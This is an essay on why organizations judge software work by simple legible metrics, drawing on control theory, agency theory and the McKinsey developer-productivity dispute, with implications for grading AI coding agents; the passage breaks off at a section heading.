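# Why organizations judge software work by simple metrics, and what this means for grading AI coding agents

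## Judging software work without being able to read it

A software metric is a number that describes a program or the work of making it, such as the lines of code a developer wrote in a month or the share of tests a program passes. Organizations use these numbers to decide whom to promote, which supplier to pay and which team needs help. Many of the people who make these decisions cannot judge the code by reading it, either because they never learned to program or because they are responsible for far more code than one person can read. A common explanation for the popularity of simple metrics is that people who cannot assess the work count something instead.

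Whether that explanation is right matters more now that companies use coding agents, AI systems that write and change code over many steps with little human input. An agent can write code for people who couldn't write it themselves, and those people still have to decide whether it is good.

### From request to release

Most software grows by small changes. Someone asks for a feature or reports a bug, and a developer edits a separate copy of the code until the change seems to work. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. *About pull requests*, a help page from the code-hosting site GitHub, describes what happens next. Computers run automated checks on the change, including tests, which are programs that run the code and check that it gives the expected result. Other developers read the changed lines, comment on them and ask for revisions.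 Once the required checks have passed and the reviewers are satisfied, someone merges the change, and users get it in the next release.

Few people need to read the code before a change is accepted. By its own account, Google asks another engineer to confirm that a change is appropriate and does what its author claims, and one such approval is enough by default. In many open-source projects, a maintainer, who is a developer responsible for the codebase, decides whether to accept the change. Everyone else sees a closed request, a list of passed checks and, later, a program that runs.

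### What shows at once and what shows late

Code quality is how correct, secure, understandable and easy to change code is, beyond whether it runs today. These qualities become apparent at very different times.

Anyone can see whether a program starts and does what was asked in ordinary use. Tests check more, but only the cases their writers thought of, so a mistake in handling leap days can go unnoticed for years. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, and 99.1% reported accepting AI-written code that later proved to contain a subtle bug. That percentage is a share of developers, not of code, so it isn't an error rate, but it shows that code can look correct to a professional and still be wrong.

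A program with a security flaw behaves like one without it until an attacker finds the flaw, and if no attacker does, the owner may never learn of it. Code reviewers seldom mention security. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review*, a 2024 survey of the research, reports that about 1% of review comments are about it.

Poorly structured code slows down later work. A developer might need a week for a change that should have taken a day, and by then few people connect the delay with code that somebody approved months earlier. Programmers call this build-up of extra work technical debt. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) collected informal writing about "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and an AI writes the program. Of 114 passages about the quality of the results, 68% fell under the heading "fast but flawed". These writers kept the code as long as it worked, though they knew the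 debt was growing.

Review is the main point at which another person looks for the problems that surface late, but people disagree about its purpose. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers at Microsoft, and both groups named finding defects as the main reason for review, according to *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025). *Critique*, a chapter by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs on Google's review tool, gives the main goal as readable and maintainable code. Practice seems closer to Google's goal. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a hand count of more than 1,400 changes that developers made in response to review in two open-source projects, of which 75% concerned maintainability and 25% concerned what the code did. The same paper cites research on Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in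 changes that reviewers approved. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites an estimate that 14% of reviews are shallow.

So code review does more to make code easier to change than to find hidden bugs. Anyone who doesn't open the review discussion sees only a single mark of approval.

### Who judges the work

Fellow developers who review a change see the most because they read the code itself, but even they can struggle to judge it. A reviewer has to work out what the author was trying to do before judging whether the code does it, and AI makes that harder. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which draws on developers' comments, describes AI code as polished enough to look right whether or not it is, with no author's intention to check it against.

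An engineering manager may read some code, but mostly sees which requests the team has finished, how long they took and what broke afterwards. In *How to empower software delivery teams as a business leader*, a guide from the DORA research program on software delivery, Fenton, Kropf and Lumma write that such managers are often praised for clearing the backlog fast and scolded when quality problems appear later. That is roughly what one would expect if people can see how fast a team works before they can see how good the work is.

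Managers higher in an organization see less detail. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's measurement system, which gives managers of small teams dashboards built around the obstacles those teams face. Leaders of groups with 50 or more engineers get dashboards that show trends and comparisons between teams. A number can also lose its context as people report it upward. Experiments have found that AI assistants cut the time for certain coding tasks by as much as 56%, and Houck and colleagues complain that leaders take this to mean the company should ship 50% more innovation. But developers spend only about 15% of the day writing new code, so even if the full saving applied to all of that time, it would free about 8% of the day.

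Sean Goedecke's essay on large technology firms, *Seeing like a software company*, lists what a department head can know or do. The head knows every current project, can get a list of everything the department shipped last quarter, can plan at least a quarter ahead and can redirect people in an emergency. Goedecke points out that shipping high-quality software is not on the list.

A board member or a customer sees the product, the price and the delivery date. One advantage of not seeing the code is that they can focus on whether the software is useful. Fenton and colleagues advise executives to measure software against its purpose, so a company that paid for a program to shorten response times should track response times. Reading the code would not show whether response times had fallen, and a well-written program that nobody needs would fail this test.

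### Two fixes for one bug

Suppose an online shop charges customers twice if they double-click the "Pay" button. One developer fixes this with 17 clear lines that check whether the order already has a payment before charging the card. Another writes 300 tangled lines, with a separate copy of the payment routine for each of three card types. Each copy has its own timer to ignore a second click, and the program saves card details in a temporary file that it never deletes. Both fixes pass the automated test, which clicks twice and checks that there is only one charge.

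| Evaluator | What they see | The 17-line fix | The 300-line fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow developer | The changed lines | Understands it in minutes and approves | Asks for a rewrite, or skims it and approves |
| Engineering manager | A closed request, passed tests, perhaps a line count | One bug fixed | One bug fixed, apparently with far more effort |
| Executive | Totals for bugs fixed and releases made | One fix | One fix |
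| Board or customer | Whether the double charges stop, and the bill | Problem gone | Problem gone, perhaps at a higher price |

Only the fellow developer has any grounds for preferring the short fix, and only after reading both. *Small CLs*, Google's guide to keeping changes small, lets reviewers reject a change purely for its size, but size alone would not settle this case. The guide treats 100 lines as usually reasonable and 1,000 as usually too many, and the longer fix has 300. If the reviewer skims, the two fixes look equally good to everyone from the reviewer up, or the worse one looks better, because a manager who counts lines of code would credit its author with nearly 18 times as much work.

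The difference comes out later. When the shop adds a fourth type of card, the short fix needs no attention, while the long one needs a fourth copy, and the developer who gets that job will look slow. The card details stay in their file, where perhaps nobody will ever find them. (Length is not the fault in itself. Three hundred clear lines can be better than 17 cryptic ones, which is one reason a line count is such a poor guide.)

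### Gaps, proxies and legibility

The executive in the example has an expertise gap, the difference between what an evaluator would need to know to judge a piece of work directly and what the evaluator knows. The gap depends on the work as well as the person, so a reviewer with twenty years' experience also has one when reviewing an unfamiliar system. Learning to be suspicious does not close the gap. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), participants at every level of experience knew that AI code can look correct and hide deeper problems, but their ability to evaluate those problems and act on them appeared to vary with experience.

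Evaluators who can't judge a quality directly can measure a proxy for it instead. The double-click test is a proxy for correct payments. Some proxies are useful only to insiders, such as neat code, which a reviewer may take as a sign of a careful author. A legible metric is a number that someone outside the field can read, compare and report without examining the work.

The term "legible" comes from *Seeing Like a State*, a book by the political scientist James C. Scott about how governments simplify societies in order to tax and manage them. Legibility serves outsiders, often for good reason, as an example from Scott's Cato Unbound essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) shows. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work well for locals but are useless to an ambulance dispatcher, because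 several nearby towns have a Durham Road of their own, so the state calls it Route 77.

Simple measures also leave things out. Scott compares official simplifications to abridged maps, which show only what interests the official. In the late eighteenth century, forestry officials in Prussia and Saxony came close to reducing a forest to one number, the revenue its timber could yield each year. They ignored grazing, medicinal bark, insects and undergrowth. Foresters then replanted to suit the number, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. Yields were good for nearly a century before the soil was depleted. Scott adds that large companies simplify in the same way, except that their simplifications have to be profitable.

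Economists use the term credence goods, which Darby and Karni (1973) introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, for goods whose quality the buyer cannot readily judge even after using them. By contrast, a buyer can judge clothes by inspecting them in the shop and wine by drinking it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses car repairs to explain the difficulty. The customer can see whether the car now runs. If it does, the customer still cannot tell whether the mechanic did the right repair or a needlessly expensive one, and may not know whether the mechanic did the work on the bill at all.

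Dulleck and Kerschbamer also cite a Swiss finding that ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. Doctors may differ from other patients in ways besides knowledge, but the finding is consistent with sellers treating informed buyers differently.

Software is partly a credence good, because users can see a crash but not the card details in the temporary file. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers of such goods still behave honestly when a few conditions hold, one of which is that the buyer can verify what the seller did or hold the seller liable for an inadequate repair.

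Counting something is one way to cope with such a gap, but once people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In an early case from Scott's essay, France began taxing houses in the 1790s by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside and which gave a good idea of a building's size. Peasants responded by building and altering houses to have as few openings as possible. This made the count a worse guide to size and, by Scott's account, harmed rural health for more than a century.

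### Three claims to test

These ideas suggest that a lack of expertise leads people to choose legible metrics. If so, evaluators who can read code should rely on such metrics less than those who cannot, because they can also supervise how developers work (behavior control) instead of only rewarding measured results (outcome control). Goedecke's rival explanation is that large companies accept slower engineering because legibility lets them plan ahead and keep long-term promises to big customers, which they would want even if every executive could program.

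Metrics may also distort work when rewards depend on them. A developer who earns a bonus per line of code has an incentive to write a 300-line fix instead of a shorter one. But Houck and colleagues argue that gaming a metric does little harm if the only way to improve it is to do something useful, so the damage may depend on which metric an organization picks.

The last claim is that all of this also holds for AI coding agents, but findings about human developers may apply to them only in part. Agents produce code faster than people can read it, and developers in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* say that the number of reviewers has not grown to match. Unlike employees, however, agents have no salary to protect, and a grader can give an agent the same task a hundred times, or a task with a known answer, which few managers could do with their staff.

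## How a manager's technical knowledge affects what gets measured

The claim that managers rely on measured results when they cannot judge the work itself comes from organization theory, where "control" means any way of getting people to work toward an organization's goals. Later researchers tested the version in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979).

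Ouchi starts with the parts division of a large company, where comparing manufacturers' prices took far fewer people than supervising warehouse work. A purchasing staff of 22 bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouses, which stored the items and filled customers' orders, needed about 1,400 people, around 150 of them managers. The purchasing agents asked three or four manufacturers for a price, considered what they knew of each one's reliability, and chose. Competing bids gave them a fair price, so they never had to find out whether a manufacturer ran its factory well. A warehouse foreman had no price to go by, so he walked the floor, watched people pick and pack, asked why they did a job in a certain way, told some of them to stop, and checked each worker's output at the end of the day.

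### Two questions about the work

An organization that wants to control its staff by measurement can measure what people do or the results of their work. According to Ouchi, which of these is possible depends on whether the organization understands how the work produces the result well enough to write down the right steps, and whether it can measure the result.

| | The result is easy to measure | The result is hard to measure |
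|---|---|---|
| The organization knows the right steps | Behavior control or outcome control (the Apollo moon program) | Behavior control (a tin-can plant) |
| The organization does not know the right steps | Outcome control (a fashion boutique) | "Clan" control through shared professional norms (a research laboratory) |

In the tin-can plant, engineers know exactly which steps produce a can. A supervisor who sees every worker and machine follow those steps can be sure that good cans are coming out without looking at one. (It is an odd example, since cans are easy to count and inspect. Sterilizing surgical instruments would fit better, because nobody can see whether the result is clean.)

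In the boutique, by contrast, nobody can write rules that would make a fashion buyer successful, so a superior learns little from watching buyers work. But the shop can measure how far it had to mark down each buyer's leftover dresses, how fast their stock sold and how much profit it made. The superior can step in when those figures look bad.

The Apollo program could use either kind of control, because its engineers could specify every step of a trip to the moon and could easily tell whether the capsule had come back. Ouchi expects organizations with a choice to take the cheaper option. A failed flight would have cost so much that hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step.

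A research laboratory can't judge scientists by whether they follow set steps, because no list of steps leads to a breakthrough. It can't rely on their results either, because people may need 10, 20 or even 50 years to appreciate a discovery. So it hires people whose long training has taught them what good work is, and it maintains those standards through seminars, conferences and journal articles. This approach, called clan control, doesn't require many accountants, but it does require people who share values and stay long enough to learn them. Growth and high turnover make it hard to maintain, which is one reason companies often end up using rules and targets.

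Programming partly resembles both the boutique and the laboratory, because a company can see at once whether a program runs but not whether its code will be easy to change. Code review, in which one developer holds another to standards both have learned on the job, closely resembles clan control. An outsider may not recognize it as control. Ouchi describes eager young managers who see no controls, start a campaign to install some, and then run into the ones that already work. He also warns that if nobody can measure performance precisely, a control system based on measurement will probably reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior".

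Ouchi offers reasoning and illustrations but no data, and doesn't settle whose knowledge counts. Ouchi calls the secret of a good fashion buyer "beyond our understanding", but good buyers presumably understand it well enough. The paper treats knowledge of the process as a feature of the work, not of the person in charge, so the framework doesn't show whether a boutique owner who used to be a buyer would still need the markdown figures.

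### A test in 54 shops

Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, tested part of the framework on the pay of shop assistants. A fixed wage rewards behavior, since assistants earn it by doing the job as instructed, while commission rewards results.

Eisenhardt also drew on agency theory, the branch of economics about people who hire others to act for them. It adds the ideas that managers can buy information about what workers do, for instance by hiring more supervisors or asking for more reports, and that paying for results moves risk onto the workers. A sales assistant on commission can work hard through a bad month and earn little, and will usually want extra pay for taking that risk.

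These ideas led to four predictions. Shops should be more likely to pay a fixed wage when selling follows a routine, when managers can easily watch the staff, when commissions are expensive to administer, and when sales depend heavily on luck.

Eisenhardt sampled all 95 specialty stores in a suburban shopping center in the San Francisco Bay Area, and 54 gave usable answers. Stores suited the test because they hired casually and lost staff quickly, which left little room for clan control. She judged how routine the selling was by how much service customers received, how much effort they put into choosing, how long a typical sale took and how long a new assistant needed to learn the job. She judged how easily managers could watch salespeople by the floor space, the number of employees and the number of salespeople per supervisor.

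Of the 54 stores, 33 paid a fixed wage and 21 paid at least partly by commission. All four predictions held, though the evidence on luck was weak. Routine mattered most by far. Together the four factors explained 49% of the variation in how stores paid, and a formula based on them sorted 45 of the 54 stores (83%) correctly. Guessing "fixed wage" for every store would have been right 61% of the time. Eisenhardt tested the formula on the same stores used to create it, so it would probably do somewhat worse on other stores.

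Small chains, for which commissions were a burden to run, tended to supervise their staff more closely. Eisenhardt took this as a sign that supervision and pay for results can replace each other, contrary to an argument by Ouchi and Maguire, who had studied control in company hierarchies. The gap hypothesis depends on something like this being true, because if managers who can't supervise don't turn to results instead, there is no reason to expect a lack of expertise to increase the use of metrics.

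But these shops also show that managers can rely on results even when they know as much about the work as their staff do. The manager of a camera shop may know more about selling cameras than the assistants do, but the model still predicts that the assistants will be paid on commission, because a long conversation with a hesitant customer doesn't follow a script. Programming follows a script even less often, so a manager who has programmed for twenty years might want measured results for the same reason.

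Eisenhardt adds that making a dull job more interesting turns the problem of motivation into one of evaluation, and cites engineers among the examples. The shop assistants in this sample earned commission on goods they typically had not chosen, priced or advertised. Shops evidently found a sales figure worth using even though much of it was outside the assistants' control.

### From the process to the person in charge

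Kirsch (1996), in *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations*, shifted Ouchi's question from whether an organization knows the work process to whether the controller, the person trying to direct the work, understands it. Two executives can sponsor similar software projects even though one has run a dozen and the other has never worked on one. According to Kirsch, a theory of control that leaves out this difference is incomplete for complex work without a fixed routine.

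The reasoning is easiest to follow for behavior control, which takes both information about what people are doing and enough knowledge to tell whether it is right. An executive who sits through every design meeting without following the discussion is in no position to direct it. An expert who never hears about the meetings has nothing to direct. Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction, and a simple model of it looks like this:

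B = a + bM + cK + dMK

Here B is the amount of behavior control, M is how closely the controller monitors the work, K is the controller's knowledge, and researchers estimate the other letters from data. One more unit of monitoring changes behavior control by b + dK. If d is positive, monitoring adds more behavior control when the controller knows more.

The survey covered 96 people who had taken part in 32 systems development projects. Kirsch looked at the three kinds of control in Ouchi's framework and added self-control, in which people set their own goals and check their own progress.

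The amount of behavior control depended on an interaction between monitoring and the project sponsor's knowledge of systems development. Outcome control depended on how much controllers monitored behavior and how measurable the outcomes were. The abstract in *Organization Science* reports no effect of knowledge on outcome control. Self-control depended on how measurable the outcomes were and on the sponsor's knowledge. None of the factors in the survey predicted clan control.

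Suppose a former programmer and a former accountant each sponsored the fix for the online shop whose customers paid twice when they double-clicked. Both can check that the double charges stopped by Friday and that the work stayed within budget. Only the former programmer can read the 300-line fix and tell the developer to replace it with a check for an existing payment. Both sponsors use the same numbers, but the accountant has no judgment of the code to weigh alongside them.

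This survey is too small to carry much weight. Its 96 responses come from 32 projects, and people on the same project describe the same events, so the responses contain less information than 96 independent ones would. A sample this size can also miss a moderate effect, so knowledge may have had some influence on outcome control that the survey didn't detect. The data are self-reported. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since a sponsor who supervises developers closely for a year will learn a good deal about software.

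### Clients who lead projects

People outside the IT department also control software projects. In *Portfolios of Control Modes and IS Project Management*, Kirsch (1997) used four case studies to explore why people combine different kinds of control. The study found that a system's users play a critical role in controlling projects, alongside IT managers. Users usually know less about programming, so comparing them with IT managers is a good way to test whether technical knowledge affects what gets measured.

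Kirsch, Sambamurthy and colleagues (2002), in *Controlling Information Systems Development Projects*, surveyed 69 pairs of one client and one project leader. As liaisons, the clients represented the business and tried to keep the project useful, on time and within budget. The results for behavior and outcome control were largely consistent with earlier research.

*Week 6 Kirsch et al. (2002)_Yiran*, a class summary by Yiran, reports that clients used outcome control when outcomes were easy to measure, as expected. They also used behavior control when they could observe the work, but the expected interaction between their ability to observe the work and their understanding of systems development did not appear. This weakens the 1996 finding, in which knowledge affected behavior control through that interaction.

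Clients who could watch the work without understanding it tended to use clan control. They seem to have relied on values and goals they shared with the team, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people turn to numbers because they lack technical knowledge. They may have used numbers as well, because a client can use several kinds of control at once. Someone who sees developers every week can also form a view of whether they are careful and honest without being able to judge their code. Many evaluators, such as a board member who gets a quarterly report, don't have that opportunity.

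Liu and Wang (2014), in *User liaisons' perspective on behavior and outcome control in IT projects*, found nearly the opposite of the 1996 result. In data from 63 completed projects, liaisons with more IT experience used less behavior control and more outcome control. Outcome control was also associated with better-run projects. Behavior control made no significant difference overall, though it worked better for liaisons who could easily observe the work and measure its results.

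The link between experience and a focus on results may be partly a matter of definition, because years of experience with IT are not the same as understanding how developers build a system. Experienced liaisons may also have learned that telling professionals how to do their jobs achieves little. Liu and Wang consider outcome control suitable for liaisons, whose strength is their knowledge of the business.

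Alternatively, specifying a good result may take knowledge. A liaison who has watched a few payment systems fail might insist on a test that double-clicks the "Pay" button, while a beginner would ask for a payment page that works. Expertise would then change which results people ask for, and an expert might use more measures than a novice and choose them better. Liu and Wang also found that control varied by industry and type of project, so there may be no single answer.

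Evidence from outsourcing, where the developers work for another company, gives more support to the idea that managers rely on metrics when they lack technical knowledge. Rustagi, King and Kirsch (2008) studied how many formal controls clients place on IT suppliers, and how much they use them, in *Predictors of Formal Control Usage in IT Outsourcing Partnerships*. According to the summary in *The Amount of Control in Offshore Software Development Projects*, clients used less formal control if they had technical knowledge, knew how to manage relationships or trusted the supplier. But formal control includes instructions about how to work as well as targets for results, and clients may have reduced either one, so the finding only partly supports a link between lack of knowledge and metrics.

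A larger study, *Information Systems Projects and Individual Developer Outcomes* (2018), covered 1,230 developers in 130 teams. Managers who knew more about their projects put more process controls in place, which reduced the harmful effect of technical risk on developers' performance and stress. This is roughly what we would expect from the 1996 survey. But only 20 managers ran those teams, which is a small sample for learning about managers. Knowledge of a project can also include much besides programming.

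### Why budgets are easier to measure than maintainability

Managers who decide to measure results still have to choose which ones, and their technical knowledge may affect that choice less than the available numbers do. *Performance Evaluation Metrics for Information Systems Development* (Banker and Kemerer, 1992) models a software project as a contract between a user who wants a system and a developer who builds it. The two have somewhat different goals, and the user can't monitor the developer directly, so the contract has to rely on metrics. It needs several because a system has to succeed in several ways.

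Banker and Kemerer compare metrics by their sensitivity and precision. Roughly, a metric is sensitive if it changes a lot when the developer works differently, and precise if little else changes it. They argue that companies favor metrics that score fairly well on both. Their model is about incentives, but the criteria are useful for any metric a manager uses to judge what a developer has done.

Maintainability, the ease with which developers can change code later, is hard to measure. Suppose a developer at the online shop spends five extra days tidying the payment code. The delivery date slips by five days, and everyone notices. After that, each change to the payment code takes four days less on average. But some changes are much harder than others, so suppose the time they take has a standard deviation of ten days. A manager would have to compare about 50 changes to tidied code with 50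 changes to untidied code before the four-day saving was twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. On average, the tidying would have saved more time than it took after only two changes.

Managers who want numbers that respond quickly and clearly tend to prefer budget and schedule to maintainability. Programming experience doesn't make a noisy measure of maintainability more precise, but an expert manager can also read the code to find out whether it is easy to change.

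### More metrics, or fewer alternatives?

Managers who lack technical expertise might use more metrics, or they might use about as many but be unable to supervise the work in other ways. The evidence fits the second explanation somewhat better. The 1996 survey found that knowledge was linked to supervision but not to outcome control, and the 2018 study also links knowledge to supervision. The outsourcing results partly support the first explanation, but Liu and Wang's experienced liaisons contradict both, since they measured more and supervised less.

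None of these studies directly tested the use of simple metrics. The surveys measured outcome control, which includes both a client insisting that a payroll system pay everyone correctly and a manager setting a target for the number of finished tasks. Expert managers might insist more on correct results and rely less on task targets, and a survey that combined the two could show no change.

Most of the data are also old. In 1996, a sponsor who wanted to know what developers were doing generally had to ask someone. Now a manager can open a dashboard that counts each developer's changes to the code. In the earlier theory, behavior control was the option for people who knew how the work should be done. A count of changes is information about behavior, but it is also a legible metric, so a manager with a large expertise gap can use it as easily as an expert can. Surveys from before such dashboards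 became common can't show whether managers use these counts as a substitute for judging the work.

If a gap in a manager's technical knowledge mainly takes away the option of judging the code directly, a company that puts an engineer in charge of a department should still expect to use dashboards. The engineer will probably also want to know about budgets and delivery dates. The engineer would help in cases like the two fixes for the double charge, where somebody has to read the code to tell which is better.

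## Other reasons managers ask for numbers

An engineer who takes over a department may keep its dashboard for reasons that have little to do with being able to read code. A superior may want evidence of progress, there may be more developers than anyone could follow, customers may suspect the team of overbilling, or the company may already own software that produces the numbers. Several of these reasons usually apply at once. A typical chief executive knows little about code, runs a large organization and answers to a board, so we can't tell which of these conditions leads them to ask for numbers. We can tell these explanations apart only when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

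| Explanation | Why the manager wants a number | Demand should fall if |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise gap | The manager can't judge the code | The manager learns to judge it |
| Accountability upward | A superior wants evidence of performance | The superior stops asking |
| Size | There is too much work to look at | The group shrinks |
| Outside distrust | Outsiders doubt the group's own judgment | Outsiders come to trust it |
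| Cheap data | The tools already produce the number | The number starts to cost money or effort |

### Evidence for a superior

Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied employees at five levels of hierarchy. Like Ouchi's later framework, they tie behavior control to knowing how the work leads to the result. They attribute output measurement instead to managers' need for legitimate evidence of performance.

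Evidence is legitimate, roughly, if someone who wasn't there will accept it. The team lead at the online shop has read the 17-line fix for the double charge and knows it is good, but the lead's director can't check that opinion. Praise for a favorite developer can also sound like favoritism in a way that "We closed 40 bugs this quarter, up from 31" does not. So even a manager with the expertise to judge the work may need a number, because what the manager knows is hard to pass on.

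Ouchi and Maguire also found that the two kinds of control were independent, which doesn't fit the gap hypothesis well. Eisenhardt's results for small shop chains suggest that the two are related. But Kirsch's 1996 survey linked knowledge only to supervision, which is more consistent with independence.

Demand for numbers also passes easily from one level of a hierarchy to the next. In a survey of 2,363 people in 215 departments, the amount of behavior control at one level was almost unrelated to the amount at the next, apparently because supervision depends on local conditions, but output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss. If a vice president wants figures from directors, the directors will want figures from managers, and a team lead may have to collect numbers that don't help run the team.

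Accountability and expertise are harder to separate than the table suggests. The director wants a bug count partly because the director can't judge the fix, so the lack of expertise that matters may be one or two levels above the person who collects the number. If so, the superior's knowledge should predict the use of metrics better than the manager's own. The surveys of software projects covered the knowledge of the sponsor or client in control, but not that of the person the sponsor reported to, so they may have missed an effect of expertise.

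### More work than anyone can read

If each of a team lead's eight developers opens three pull requests a week, and each request takes 20 minutes to read, the lead can read them all in eight hours. A director with eight such teams would need 64 hours a week, and a vice president with eight such directors would need 512, which even the best programmer in the company could not manage.

The evidence that size matters comes from retail. *The relationship between organizational structure and organizational control* (Ouchi, 1977) compared 78 department store companies and found that the larger ones relied more on output measures. Size had this effect through the number of management levels, the number of separate departments and how similar the tasks within a department were. The companies' structure and the kind of customers they served together accounted for about 33% of the variation in how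 they controlled their staff.

Unlike the gap hypothesis, this explanation predicts that a startup founded by an engineer will begin to measure as it grows, even though the founder knows as much about code as before. Any gap that develops would come from a lack of time, so a programming course would not help this founder, though it might help an accountant in the same job.

Unlike the accountant, the founder can still use their expertise to check the dashboard each week against five pull requests chosen at random.

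Department stores may also be a poor guide to software. Every department has a sales figure, all in the same currency. Managers at a growing software company feel the same need for comparable numbers but have none as good as sales.

### Numbers for people who doubt the experts

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that experts adopt strict numerical rules mainly when powerful outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defenses, had plenty of expertise. But when railroads, electricity companies and rival government agencies attacked its projects in the mid-twentieth century, the Corps responded with increasingly uniform rules for calculating costs and benefits.

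Experts in more secure positions kept more of their discretion. French state engineers also made calculations, but their standing let them rely more on their own judgment. In 1853, British actuaries told a parliamentary committee that no fixed rule could replace a competent actuary's judgment about whether an insurance company was sound. Outsiders knew no more about actuarial work than about dams, so differences in outsiders' knowledge can't explain why one group gave up its discretion and another kept it.

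Porter argues that numbers persuade suspicious people because they limit the discretion of whoever reports them. Accountability to a superior is a different motive, because a superior may trust a manager completely and still need a figure for the next report. If Porter is right, we would expect a team to report more numbers after missing a big deadline, even though nobody's knowledge has changed.

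Porter chose a few historical cases to study in depth, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is. There is a little evidence from software. In Rustagi, King and Kirsch's outsourcing study, formal controls were fewer where trust was higher, but also where technical knowledge was greater. Remote work may matter too. The consulting firm McKinsey argued for measuring developers partly on the grounds that companies need objective measurements to keep their confidence in staff who work from home.

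### The McKinsey dispute

McKinsey made that argument in *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity*, an August 2023 article that annoyed many programmers. McKinsey complains that companies measure software development far less than sales or customer operations. It rejects the belief that only trained engineers know enough to assess other engineers, and calls the idea that leaders can't understand software engineering outdated.

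McKinsey built on two sets of measures that the industry already had. The DORA measures cover how often, how fast and how safely a team releases changes. SPACE, a framework from GitHub and Microsoft Research, adds matters such as developers' satisfaction and how often people interrupt them. McKinsey's own additions were:

- the share of time developers spend writing, building and testing code, which it says top technology companies try to raise to as much as 70%
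- a survey that compares a company's tools and working practices with those of its peers
- "contribution analysis", which uses a proprietary algorithm and data from task-tracking software to assess what each person adds to the team's work
- a score for the skills of the company's developers

Nearly 20 companies had used the approach. McKinsey reported that customers found 20% to 30% fewer defects and that customer satisfaction ratings rose by 60 percentage points. It gave no figures for similar companies that did not use the approach, so these gains could have had other causes.

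McKinsey was more careful than some of its critics implied. It warned against counting lines of code and against judging individuals by how frequently software is released. It also advised executives who aren't engineers to start with a primer on how software development works, which implies that using the numbers takes some expertise.

In one of its success stories, a company found that its most talented developers were spending too much time in design sessions and coordinating between teams, so it changed their roles to let them write more code. That may have been the right decision, but a design session in which a senior developer talks a colleague out of a 300-line fix can be worth more than a day of coding, and a task tracker doesn't show the difference between that session and an unproductive one.

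*Measuring developer productivity?* is the best-known reply to McKinsey. It was written by Gergely Orosz, a former engineering manager who writes a newsletter for software engineers, and Kent Beck, the programmer who created the development method extreme programming. They call McKinsey's thinking absurdly naive, but they take the demand for numbers seriously. They say articles like McKinsey's are for chief executives and finance chiefs who have almost no experience of software development and see engineering as just another department.

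Beck recalls a meeting at which sales and engineering leaders reported on their quarter. A typical sales leader had aimed for $600,000 and brought in $520,000, took responsibility for the shortfall and explained how the team would reach $650,000 next time. The leader could also say, if asked, which salespeople had missed their quotas and by how much. The engineering leaders reported that they had shipped one feature and were slightly behind on some maintenance. When people asked about delays, the engineering leaders talked about technical debt and programming interfaces, which the non-engineers didn't really understand. Orosz and Beck add that engineering probably costs a company more than sales does.

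The executives' confusion supports the gap hypothesis, but the rest of the story suggests another reason for wanting numbers. Sales leaders had quotas too, and a chief executive who had spent twenty years in sales would presumably still want to see them. The sales figure is useful because it is close to what the company wants, which is money. Engineering stands out mainly because no single figure sums up the result, and less because executives can't judge the craft.

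Orosz and Beck make a similar point by dividing software work into effort (planning and coding), output (the code and the feature), outcome (what customers do differently) and impact (value that flows back to the company, such as revenue). Measures of effort are the easiest to collect and the most likely to distort the work. Profit, by contrast, gives everyone the same goal, but nobody can say who earned it. They object that nearly all of McKinsey's additions measure effort or output. The McKinsey framework also includes the DORA measures, which Orosz and Beck place under outcome and impact. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, therefore went too far when it summarized their objection as a criticism of the whole framework.

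In the second part of their reply, Beck and Orosz suggest that executives who ask about productivity often really want to know whether the next million dollars should go to engineering, sales or marketing. A productivity score would not settle that. They recommend copying oil companies, which drill several exploratory wells and invest more where they find something. Beck also thinks that executives who rely on "data" when they don't need to seem to be running from responsibility. Porter similarly observed that officials can use numbers to make a decision without appearing to have made one.

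The reply contains two good counterexamples to the gap hypothesis. One is a technology chief who has to dismiss the least productive 10% of engineers. Orosz and Beck believe that any hands-on manager could name the weakest performers at once. But senior leaders sometimes don't want line managers involved in layoffs, so they may count pull requests or closed tasks instead, knowing that the counts are wrong. The company has the expertise and chooses not to use it. The other is Beck, who timed the gaps between his own test runs while writing sample code for a book and found the results enlightening. Nobody was better placed to judge that code by reading it. (Both examples come from the personal experience of two people, as does most of their reply.)

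### Numbers that cost almost nothing

A task tracker already records how many tasks each developer closed last month, so anyone with access can get the figure in seconds. An expert needs hours to assess the same work. Ouchi wrote in 1979 that qualitative rules should cost more to administer than quantitative ones. McKinsey promoted its approach as inexpensive because it could use surveys or data that a company already had.

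Other firms sell the dashboards. *Wielding The Double-Edged Sword Of Software Engineering Insights*, by an analyst at the market research firm Forrester, mentions four of them: Swarmia, LinearB, Jellyfish and DX. It reports that business leaders want metrics to show whether AI tools are worth their price, and that this has renewed interest in such products.

If managers asked for numbers mainly because the data was easy to get, two companies with the same task tracker would use the same measures whoever ran them, and a manager's favorite metric would change when the company bought a new tool. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens. The existence of vendors is weak evidence, since they may be meeting existing demand. Companies also seem unlikely to use only the numbers they already have. LinkedIn, for example, sends its developers a survey of about 30 questions every quarter and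 built its own software to run it. Easy access probably affects which numbers a manager looks at more than it affects whether the manager wants numbers at all.

### Do expert managers do better?
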